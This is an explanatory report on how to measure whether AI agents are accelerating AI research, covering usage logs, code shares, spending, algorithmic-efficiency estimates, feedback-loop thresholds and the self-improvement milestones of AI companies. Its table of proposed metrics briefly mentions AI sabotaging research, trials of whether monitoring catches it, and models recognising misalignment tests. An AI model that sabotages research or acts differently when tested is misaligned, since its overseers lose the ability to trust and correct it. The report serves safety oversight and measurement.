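Logs record what people and agents did, so researchers don't have to rely on people's memories. The main weakness of using logs to measure time savings is that someone still has to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates time savings factors of about 1.5 to 13 for seven technical staff on tasks they did with Claude Code. METR treats these factors as a soft upper limit on the true uplift, because people choose to use an agent for the tasks that suit it.

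Epoch AI used a similar method to study OpenAI from outside. The code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is public, so anyone can see what its developers add each day. Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long each accepted change would take an experienced engineer working by hand. In the second quarter of 2026, the 41 core contributors added changes estimated to take more than 24 hours by hand on 8% of their working days, compared with 2% a year earlier.

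No engineer could do that much by hand in a day, so AI was very probably helping. The size of the gain is much less certain, because the highest of the three estimates for a typical change was 2.5 times the lowest, and because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

Companies can also use logs to measure how much help agents still need. At OpenAI, agents succeeded more often in July 2026 than in January on tasks of several lengths. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The time people spend on these interventions reduces the gain from using agents, and a count of finished tasks doesn't include that time.

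Anthropic's test of research judgement also uses logs. At 129 moments when the researcher had taken a wrong turn, Mythos Preview's suggested next step was better than the researcher's 64% of the time. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, suggestions from Anthropic's models were better only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, the model would win about 42% of the time overall, but nobody has measured how common each kind is. Even a fair comparison would show only who chooses better, not how much more a researcher achieves with the model's advice.

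### From lines of code to research output

Claude's share of the code that Anthropic merges rose from a few per cent before February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. This share doesn't measure whether the company produces more code than before. Anthropic also reports a more useful figure, the amount of code merged per engineer. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

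Together, the two figures imply that the code not attributed to Claude could still amount to 1.6 times the old daily total per engineer (20% of eight). According to Anthropic, this remainder includes some of Claude's code that its system missed and code generated automatically by other programs, so people aren't necessarily typing more than they used to.

Anthropic says the eightfold figure is almost certainly an overstatement of the gain in productivity. Kwa has tried to work out what it implies for research. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time, AI helps only with coding, and ε is 1. Eight times as much code then means

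8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times as much research output per person

The estimated rise in output hardly depends on how well code can replace other work. If code replaces other work badly (ε = 0.5), coding must have become 23 times as fast, researchers now spend only 17% of their time on it, and their output rises 2.75-fold. If code replaces other work well (ε = 2), coding is only 4.8 times as fast, researchers spend 83% of their time on it, and their output rises 2.9-fold. Anthropic could find out which case is closer to the truth by measuring how its staff spend their time.

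The estimate depends much more on the assumption that coding used to take half of the time, which Kwa based on conversations with colleagues. The simple formula gives 1.9 times the output if coding took 30% of the time and 4.3 times if it took 70%.

The new code may also be worth less per line. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is longer by a factor of 1.8, the increase after correcting for length is about 4.4-fold. Kwa also allows for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, and gets an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1. Researchers may also write code because it has become fun, which would lower the estimate, but AI probably helps with work other than coding, which would raise it. Kwa's central figure is 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

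Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI had brought it "well short of" a lasting doubling in the overall pace of its progress. This is compatible with AI helping each researcher produce 2.5 times as much. By Greenblatt's rule, that increase makes research about 1.7 times as fast on the same chips, and a doubling would require each researcher to produce about 3.5 times as much. Anthropic has not published the method behind its estimate.

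Other steps can also delay the extra code. At Anthropic, human review became a bottleneck when staff and AI agents began producing code faster than people could review it. The company now has Claude check every proposed change first, and estimates that such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website.

### Money and compute spent on agents

By mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using over $7,000. The median had been close to zero in February and about $150 in June, according to Willison's description of OpenAI's chart. Willison guesses that a jump in late July came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

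Spending $600 a day adds up to $150,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI would be unlikely to allow this if it thought agents were useless, but its own cost is lower than the customer price, and the amount spent is weak evidence of how much the company gets in return. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. AI may have helped, but the company also had much more compute by then.

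In July, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference, which means running agents that write code for its own staff, had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues, who quote the statement, found no public figure for the share itself. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at no more than 1%. It could have risen from 0.01% to 1%, which would still be small, or from 0.5% to 50%.

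The share of research spending that goes to agents shows how important the company thinks they are. A company that wants the most research for its money would divide its spending so that an extra dollar brings the same benefit whichever input it buys. Under that assumption, an input's share of spending equals its elasticity. If agents account for 10% of research spending, 1% more agent labour increases research effort by 0.1%.

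Cunningham and colleagues use this to estimate how much a better model helps. Older studies imply that one more ECI point is worth about 15–30% more agent labour. At a 10% share of spending, each point would add 1.5–3% to research effort, and at 50% it would add 7.5–15%. Their threshold for self-sustaining acceleration is 15%. They warn that the 15–30% range is out of date and combines studies of different tasks and models, so the result mainly shows why they want companies to publish the share.

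### Fourteen metrics for AI companies

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics. Some track how much research AI does and how fast AI improves. Others track whether people can still supervise the work, which becomes harder as agents produce more of it. The last column of the table lists weaknesses that Chan and colleagues point out, along with other obvious ways to distort each metric.

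| Metric | What it would reveal | Who could collect it | How someone could distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI scores on research tasks | Which work AI might soon take over | Companies, outside testers | Train on the tests or hide weak results |
| People, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks | Whether people still add anything | Companies, outside researchers | Choose tasks that favour one side |
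| Trials with an AI told to sabotage research | Whether monitoring would catch it | Companies | Use sabotage that is easy to spot |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | How much supervision AI needs | Companies, outside testers | Train models to pass; models may also recognise a test |
| Compute needed for a fixed score | How fast efficiency improves | Companies, outsiders roughly | Pick a flattering benchmark |
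| Staff surveys | Perceived gains by task and team | Companies, hired survey firms | Ask about speed instead of value |
| AI's part in major decisions | Whether AI influences training and release | Companies | Staff play down AI's role |
| How researchers spend their time | Which work people still do | Companies, with tracking software | Change the categories |
| Defects in AI's work | Whether review keeps up | Companies | Define defects narrowly |
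| Real attempts by AI to subvert research | How often AI undermines its users | Companies | Look less hard |
| Number and performance of researchers | Whether fewer people do the work | Companies, outsiders from public profiles | Change job titles |
| Compute by purpose | Growth in the use of internal agents | Companies, outsiders roughly | Count agents' work as experiments |
| Compute as a share of research spending | A shift from labour to machines | Companies | Change the internal price of compute |
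| Lists of what AI may do without approval | How much freedom agents have | Companies | Require approvals that are only a formality |

Companies might overstate the figures to impress investors and recruits, or understate them to avoid government intervention. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies hire outside organisations to collect some of the data with a standard method. Governments could receive the most sensitive figures in confidence, perhaps as totals for the whole industry.

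Looking at several metrics together also helps. If compute's share of spending rises, the company may be automating research or may have started a bigger training run. If internal agents' share of compute rises too, and researchers spend less time writing code, automation becomes the more likely explanation. A company would find it harder to distort all three figures consistently than just one.

### The data economists want

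Cunningham and colleagues ask for data that would help them estimate the strength of the feedback loop. Most of it could come only from the companies.

| Request | What it would reveal | How someone could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending on staff, experiments and agents over time | How much each input matters and how fast total effort grows | Move costs between categories |
| Compute used to train each model since 2024 | How much progress came from better methods | Leave out later stages of training |
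| Trials that randomly give teams more labour or compute | Whether labour can make up for scarce chips | Publish only convenient results |
| Managers' estimates of progress with more staff or compute | The same, much more cheaply | Managers ask for what they want more of |
| AI results on real training problems, by amount spent | Where agents are better value than people | Choose problems that suit agents |
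| The share of technical advances that AI produced | How much AI discovers by itself | Count minor adjustments as advances |

The survey of managers would be the easiest to start with. Managers would estimate how much more progress their team would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Suppose a manager answers 1.1, 1.2 and 2 times as much. The separate gains multiply to only 1.32, far less than the gain from doubling both, so labour and compute each add little without the other, and a shortage of chips would soon limit what a large number of AI researchers could do. If the answers were 1.5, 1.5 and 2, the separate gains would multiply to 2.25, and labour could largely make up for a lack of compute. Whitfill and Wu's estimates from past company data could not distinguish these cases.

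A trial that gave randomly chosen teams more people would provide stronger evidence than managers' guesses, but it would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving the teams more AI labour instead.

Even accurate data could give little warning of an acceleration. Chan and colleagues point out that AI might do almost all research tasks while one human task, such as choosing the overall direction, still limits the pace. Most of the metrics would then show heavy automation but little acceleration. Once AI could do that task too, the metrics would hardly change, but research could suddenly become much faster.

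## Whether computing efficiency is improving faster overall

If AI is speeding up AI research, companies should be getting more capability out of each unit of compute, and the yearly gain should be growing. AI capabilities have improved faster since 2024, but the first acceleration came too early for AI research agents to have caused it. They probably contributed more to the 2026 acceleration, though most of the evidence is confidential. Whether that acceleration could sustain itself depends heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency is rising, and the main estimates range from about threefold to tenfold a year.

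### The gain that compute does not explain

Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they estimate how much capability the growth in training compute should have added and credit the rest to better methods. Economists estimate technological progress in a similar way, as the growth in output that extra labour and equipment don't explain.

Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores 16 ECI points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points, so Anthropic would have needed about 12 times as much compute to gain those 16 points with its old methods. If it used four times as much, its methods became three times as efficient, or six times as efficient if it used twice as much.

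AI companies have published little about training compute since 2024, so outsiders have to guess which case is right. If they guess wrong, their estimate of algorithmic progress will also be wrong.

### From threefold to tenfold a year

Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that pretraining becomes three times as efficient each year, and estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold yearly gains for training as a whole. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, December 2025), the work behind the ECI, estimates a gain of about sixfold a year. After three years, a threefold yearly gain makes training 27 times as efficient, and a tenfold gain makes it 1,000 times as efficient.

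The estimates differ partly because they cover different things. A study of pretraining leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Companies have put much more effort into that stage since 2024.

Researchers also have to decide whether to count better data as an efficiency gain. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of yearly training recipes and yearly public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At their largest scale, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. A comparison that trained every model on the same text would miss most of that gain.

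The feedback loop depends partly on where the gains come from. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering pretraining data may bring only a one-time improvement, but that AI might keep producing better material for reinforcement learning.

### Kaplan's correction

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years (Kaplan, 2026). He also disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

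Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, said many of the models used far less than 10^26, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the figure includes reinforcement learning. But "most" allows for exceptions, and a reply to that post suggests the Mythos and Fable models used more.

Overestimating training compute leads outsiders to underestimate algorithmic progress only if their estimates are too high by a growing factor. If they guessed three times too high for every model, they would still get the growth rate of compute right. But suppose effective compute rose 30-fold in a year, and outsiders thought training compute had risen fivefold when it had risen only threefold. They would credit better methods with a sixfold gain, when the true gain was tenfold.

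Kaplan's statement that algorithms dominated makes this second case more likely, so it favours the higher estimates. But the correction also affects the figure of 4.5 ECI points per doubling, which comes from comparing models' scores with their estimated compute. If outsiders overestimated compute most for the best models, each doubling is worth more points than they thought. A given rise in score would then represent a smaller gain in effective compute, which would offset part of the increase in the estimates. To calculate the net effect, researchers would need the training compute of each model.

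Faster past progress may also leave less room for future progress. Forethought estimated a gap of five powers of ten between frontier training and the human brain, assuming a model trained with 10^29 operations. If a model of similar ability needs only 10^26, the gap shrinks to two powers of ten.

Anthropic needs a lot of compute even if its training runs are small. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

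### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some of the measured progress might disappear if companies stopped building bigger models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example using mixture of experts, a design in which each word passes through only part of the model. The design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. A company that adopts it and then scales up will later measure a large gain, but most of that gain came from scaling, and a software loop on a fixed stock of chips would not get that part.

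Gundlach and colleagues' estimates for pretraining, 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest, suggest that the effect is real. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which capability C depends on efficiency A and training compute T as follows:

C = min(A, T) × T

If A is already larger than T, better algorithms add nothing, while doubling the compute quadruples capability. Researchers who assumed the usual C = A × T would conclude that efficiency had also doubled. They would keep measuring rapid algorithmic progress until the company stopped adding compute, at which point the measured progress would immediately stop.

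Davidson accepts the objection but thinks it makes little difference, because companies probably compare each model with a fairly recent one. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The old methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. To remove the effect of scale, the company also trains a small version of the new model with 10^25 operations. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match that version, the gain at constant scale is 2.5-fold, still a large part of the 3.3-fold gain.

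These numbers are also invented, so they illustrate how to measure the bias but not its size. Kaplan's disclosure makes Davidson's view somewhat more plausible. If Anthropic's training compute has grown slowly, its recent gains came at nearly constant scale, and most of them should still be possible in a loop without extra chips. Anthropic could test this by training small versions of its newest models.

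### Public discoveries

Researchers can also look for faster progress outside the companies. In August 2026, METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* used dated records to check whether discoveries had become more frequent since January. AI agents gathered the data, and METR warns that it probably still contains mistakes.

The clearest acceleration was in software vulnerabilities, flaws that attackers might exploit.

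| Software | Vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025 | Disclosed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August |

AI clearly contributed to this rise. METR could confirm that AI found 18 of the 39 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL. But the number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited grew much more slowly, and the most serious categories grew less than the minor ones. Part of the rise may also reflect how much money people spent looking for vulnerabilities.

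Mathematics has accelerated somewhat, though METR found this hard to measure. The number of new combinatorics papers roughly doubled between January and July, but that is little evidence of their value. In 2026, AI helped to solve three problems from five established lists of open problems. That total predates November's AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which appears on three of the lists, so the case for acceleration is now stronger.

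Optimisation is the closest of the three to algorithmic efficiency, and METR found no clear acceleration there. METR examined seven long-running records, including the NanoGPT speedrun, the chess program Stockfish and Gurobi, a commercial program for solving planning problems. Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and that rate has not changed recently. Gurobi's yearly releases from 2022 to 2025 brought speed-ups of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6%. AI set the newest acknowledged record in a contest to train a small image classifier, cutting the training time by about 23%, but people had made gains of that size before.

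This is evidence against a general surge in AI-driven optimisation. It is weaker evidence against a surge within AI companies, which have good reason to keep their best methods secret and to spend far more on AI labour than a volunteer contest can. OpenAI, for instance, said that GPT-5.6 Sol ran a training process that made text generation more than 15% more efficient. None of METR's seven public series would include such a gain.

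### Tests for accelerating capability

Benchmarks show a clearer change. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures and found strong evidence that three had accelerated: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half of the time.

Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a fixed date, by how well they predicted later results rather than by fit to past data alone. It fitted each curve to the early results and checked its predictions against the next six months of data. Then it added another data point and repeated the test.

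The best predictions came from two straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves also did well, so the data don't show whether progress sped up once to a new steady rate or is still accelerating.

The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and companies may not have trained their models for these conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers easily, and progress elsewhere may have been slower.

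### Why faster progress does not show that AI caused it

The dates of the acceleration weaken the case that a feedback loop caused it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. Anthropic didn't release Claude Code until February 2025, and even then studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. People had found a better way to train models, and progress sped up without much help from AI.

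The evidence for 2026 is more direct. After 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR staff estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates of 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from other companies gave 1.4.

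METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR also discloses that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

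A rival explanation for the acceleration is increased compute for experiments, which is separate from training compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more chips. Accounting for those extra chips cuts AI's own share of the acceleration to less than half. AI may have prompted the company to buy them, but an acceleration that depends on ever more chips from outside is not self-sustaining.

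Another possibility is that Anthropic is benefiting late from the change that sped up OpenAI in 2024. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues this in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. Separate plots of each company's ECI scores show that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. If AI agents had added a second acceleration to the first, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as it originally did, but it isn't. METR itself thinks that other factors played a larger part in late 2025.

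New figures from OpenAI fit this account less well. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines how well 13 OpenAI models predict a fixed sample of the company's own code after pretraining. Since February 2026, the models' error has fallen about seven times as fast as it did from 2022 to 2025. Kaplan notes that pretraining loss, which measures this error, doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so a late start with reasoning models can't explain the acceleration.

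But larger pretraining runs or more training on similar code could also explain it. To separate the causes, OpenAI would have to publish the compute used for each point and results on other kinds of text. Even if these showed a better method, they would not prove that AI had found it. To show that, companies would also need records of who had each idea, or trials in which some teams worked with an older model.

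### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues combine these growth rates with a measure of how much AI helps research. In their calibration, acceleration sustains itself if

(growth of efficiency / growth of research inputs) × (research gain per ECI point) × 6.5 > 1

Growth rates here are in natural logarithms, so tripling counts as ln 3, or about 1.10. The first term measures how much progress each addition to research effort has brought. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both triple every year, so this term equals one. The 6.5 is the number of ECI points gained when effective compute grows by a factor of about 2.7 (one logarithmic unit).

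Each additional point must therefore raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so under this model Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to 4.8 had made its research more than about 15% more productive.

For comparison, the fourfold uplift from Anthropic's staff poll, spread over 16 points, gives

ln 4 / 16 = 0.087

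or 8.7% per point. (With compounding, this is Cunningham and colleagues' 9%.) By this calculation, the path through AI has a little over half the strength it needs.

### How the threshold depends on algorithmic progress

The assumption of threefold algorithmic progress comes from a 2024 study. If efficiency has been rising faster with the same growth in inputs, research has produced larger gains than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, so AI needs to add less research. The table's calculations, which they didn't publish, put other growth rates into their formula.

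| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Threshold if research inputs triple each year | Threshold if they quadruple |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18.4% | 23.3% |
| 3-fold | 15.4% | 19.4% |
| 6-fold | 9.4% | 11.9% |
| 10-fold | 7.3% | 9.3% |

With inputs tripling, the 8.7% is just below the threshold if progress is sixfold, reaches it at about sevenfold and exceeds it at tenfold. Sevenfold is well inside the range of published estimates, so whether AI progress was already sustaining its own acceleration depends on which estimate is right.

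Inputs may be growing faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold again. If they quadruple each year, efficiency has to rise nearly 12-fold. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of two- to threefold a year in the staff of leading companies, but You estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute grows fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. AI labour has also grown very quickly. If agents accounted for 5% of research spending and their compute grew 100-fold in a year, total inputs would grow about 3.6-fold even if all other inputs tripled.

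The two growth rates should also come from the same period. Combining a tenfold gain from 2026 with staff and chip figures from 2024 would be misleading. The first term of the formula is exact only when efficiency grows at a steady rate. If that rate is rising, the formula underestimates the return to research and sets the threshold too high.

Gains that depend on scale have the opposite effect. In Davidson's example, holding compute constant removes about a quarter of the logarithmic growth in efficiency. A correction of that size would raise the threshold for tenfold progress from 7.3% to 9.6%, so the fourfold uplift would no longer be enough.

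### Whether fourfold is too high

The 8.7% is also uncertain, and probably too high for the period it covers, because it comes from people's own estimates, which have often been inflated. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and concluded that it provided little evidence about overall risk. The 8.7% comes from a different survey, but judging what they would have done without AI was no easier for its respondents.

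Making researchers four times as productive also speeds up research by less than a factor of four, because research needs compute too. By Greenblatt's rule, multiplying labour by four makes research 4^0.55, or 2.1, times as fast. Spread over 16 points, that is 4.8% per point, which is below every threshold in the table.

The calculation also assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave no uplift. If it already made researchers 1.3 times as productive, as METR's survey respondents recalled for March 2025, the original 8.7% falls to 7.0%. Also, the survey was about Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are the gap between two other models.

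An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. If the first eight points had brought no benefit and the last eight had brought all of it, the recent gain would be 17% per point, which is above even the original threshold.

METR's finding that Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled suggests that the uplift has grown since the March poll. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses that doubling to estimate the current uplift. Training compute isn't growing any faster, so algorithmic efficiency must be growing two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, this requires four to nine times as much labour, the square of the speed-up. Ideas also get harder to find as research speeds up, so Cotra guesses that the uplift is now about tenfold. Anthropic staff informally report about twelvefold.

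If AI caused only part of the doubling, as Tadepalli and nostalgebraist argue, the uplift is lower. But the rise from fourfold to twelvefold matters more for the feedback loop than the average since 2025, because the condition for the loop depends on how much the next ECI point will add. Under Greenblatt's rule, a threefold rise in labour makes research about 1.8 times as fast. This speedup would exceed the 9.4% threshold if Anthropic's internal models were less than about six ECI points ahead of Mythos Preview, and the 15% threshold if they were less than about four points ahead.

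## Turning milestones into forecasts that can be checked

Nobody can settle a bet on whether "AI recursively improves its own hardware and code", because the claim doesn't specify how much improvement counts, who must make it or how often the process must repeat. The milestones that AI companies and forecasters use are more precise, but each leaves out something important. OpenAI said in September 2026 that one of them had been met. A month later, the forecasting service FutureSearch gave a 43% chance that the achievement OpenAI announced satisfied a stricter version of the same goal.

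### Why the claim cannot be resolved as stated

Suppose two people bet in 2025 on whether the claim would come true by the end of 2026. The one who bet yes points out that AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini models, cut Gemini's training time by 1% and edited a circuit in one of Google's chips. The other replies that people chose the problems, that the circuit edit probably made no difference, and that nobody has shown the resulting Gemini was better at finding the next improvement. Both have their facts right, but they disagree about what "recursively", "improves" and "its own" mean.

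Waiting for a more obvious case may not help. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* argues that the automation of AI research is unlikely to be one recognisable event, and that almost all of it will happen out of public view. The essay also suggests that if human researchers now make training four times as efficient each year, automated researchers might raise that to 4.8, eight or 40 times. People could describe any of these as AI improving AI, but outsiders would struggle to detect a rise from 4 to 4.8 because their estimates of the current rate already range from about three to ten times.

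### What a milestone has to specify

A forecaster can avoid most of these disputes by settling eight points before anyone gives a probability.

| Point | What the question must specify | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| System | Which models, companies and human helpers count | A large staff with AI tools passes for an AI system |
| Quantity improved | A measure, such as the compute needed to reach a fixed score | A faster kernel passes for faster progress |
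| Baseline | A period, and the code or chip that AI starts from | Poor starting code makes a 52-fold gain easy |
| AI's share of the credit | How much of the gain AI must have caused | Extra chips or staff produce the gain |
| Number of cycles | How many times an improved system must improve its successor | A single gain passes for recursion |
| Time window | A deadline and a maximum length for each cycle | Any slow improvement eventually counts |
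| Evidence | Which tests and records decide | A press release decides |
| Judge | Who decides, and what happens if data are missing | The company assesses itself |

AI's share of the credit is the hardest point to settle. One option is to count the tasks AI can do. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. A forecasting question could require a rating of at least 4 on most of them. But the ratings are Epoch AI's own judgements, and even if AI could do most of the tasks, a single task left to humans could still limit how fast research advances.

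Another option is to remove AI's changes and measure how much worse the result becomes. This is expensive, but it directly tests whether those changes caused the improvement.

The number of cycles matters because a single cycle shows only that AI improved something. It takes at least two to see whether the improved system leads to a further improvement.

### The companies' thresholds

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each have a safety policy that sets how capable a model must be at AI research before the company takes extra precautions.

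OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches High if its effect is equivalent to "giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer ...", compared with what those researchers had in 2024. It reaches Critical if it is "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it causes a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and does so "sustainably for several months". The framework's example is moving from OpenAI's model o1 to o3 in four weeks. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said this framework was still the foundation of its approach.

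Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) separates acceleration from automation. A model reaches the acceleration level if the company has used it to speed up AI development and this has resulted in "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". It reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost. Google DeepMind expects the two to appear together but thinks either could increase some risks without the other.

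Anthropic's current threshold, set in February 2026, is that AI can "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean doubling the pace of progress or doubling researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant the pace. The difference is large because, by Greenblatt's rule, doubling researchers' productivity makes research only about 1.5 times as fast if they get no more chips.

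The table compares these thresholds with OpenAI's two public targets and with Ajeya Cotra's parity milestone, which are described below.

| Milestone | Quantity improved | Baseline | AI's share of the credit | Cycles or duration | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Help for each researcher | 2024 | All of the help | Not specified | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, Critical (speed test) | Time per model generation, cut to a fifth | 2024 | AI must cause the gain | Several months | OpenAI |
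| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Pace of AI progress | "Historical rates" | AI must contribute; no minimum | Not specified | Google DeepMind |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Work of a research team | The team's present cost | All of the work | Not specified | Google DeepMind |
| Anthropic | Pace of AI progress, doubled | 2018–2024 | AI must cause the doubling | One year | Anthropic, possibly with outside review |
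| OpenAI's research intern | Research tasks lasting a few days | A skilled researcher | People direct the work | Not specified | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's automated researcher | Not specified | Not specified | People supervise the work | Not specified | OpenAI |
| Cotra's parity | Progress lost without AI or without people | The same field at the same time | Greater than that of people | Not specified | Not specified |

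OpenAI's threshold for acceleration is much harder to reach than Anthropic's. It requires a fivefold speed-up rather than a doubling, and its baseline is a year of faster progress. If frontier progress became 90% faster in April 2024, as Epoch AI's capability index suggests, then five times the new pace is more than nine times the old one.

None of these thresholds holds staff or computing power fixed, so a company could reach one partly by buying more chips. They also don't specify a number of improvement cycles. OpenAI's Critical level comes closest, because it describes a pace of four weeks per generation kept up for several months, which would cover at least three generations.

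None of these thresholds has a deadline, since their purpose is to trigger precautions. Those precautions also give the companies mixed incentives when they judge whether a threshold has been reached. OpenAI has promised to halt further development of a model that reaches Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic faces a milder requirement to pursue the relevant goals in its public safety roadmap, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Announcing an automated research intern, by contrast, triggers no restrictions and may impress investors.

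*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticizes OpenAI for never defining a "superhuman" research agent, and argues that independent evaluators should decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It notes that self-improvement was the only tracked risk in the GPT-5.5 safety report that no outside group had tested. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) described five tests of self-improvement, all still run by OpenAI.

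Anthropic allows somewhat more outside scrutiny. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company promises to publish risk reports, with sensitive details removed, and aims to have independent experts review them. Since April, its oversight trust has been able to request such a review, and the trust approves the reviewers.

### Which milestones the companies say they have met

OpenAI's research intern is the clearest case of a milestone declared met, but its description changed over time. *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (Ammon News, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying in October 2025 that it was "plausible" the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by the following September. In March 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described the target as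 an "autonomous AI research intern" that could handle tasks lasting a few days. In September 2026, OpenAI defined it as a system that carries out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", some of which would take an experienced researcher several days.

OpenAI's evidence includes the 3.1 days of agent work for each day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. OpenAI also reports rising success rates, which an AI classifier estimated from tasks with a known outcome. Researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main internal help channels, and one team has stopped holding office hours for people with broken experiments.

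The claim is plausible under the September definition, which lets people step in as often as they like. If the intern has to be autonomous, the claim is doubtful, because more than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed human help, and OpenAI says the need for steering grows with complexity. FutureSearch's 43% reflects the same doubt about the word "autonomous".

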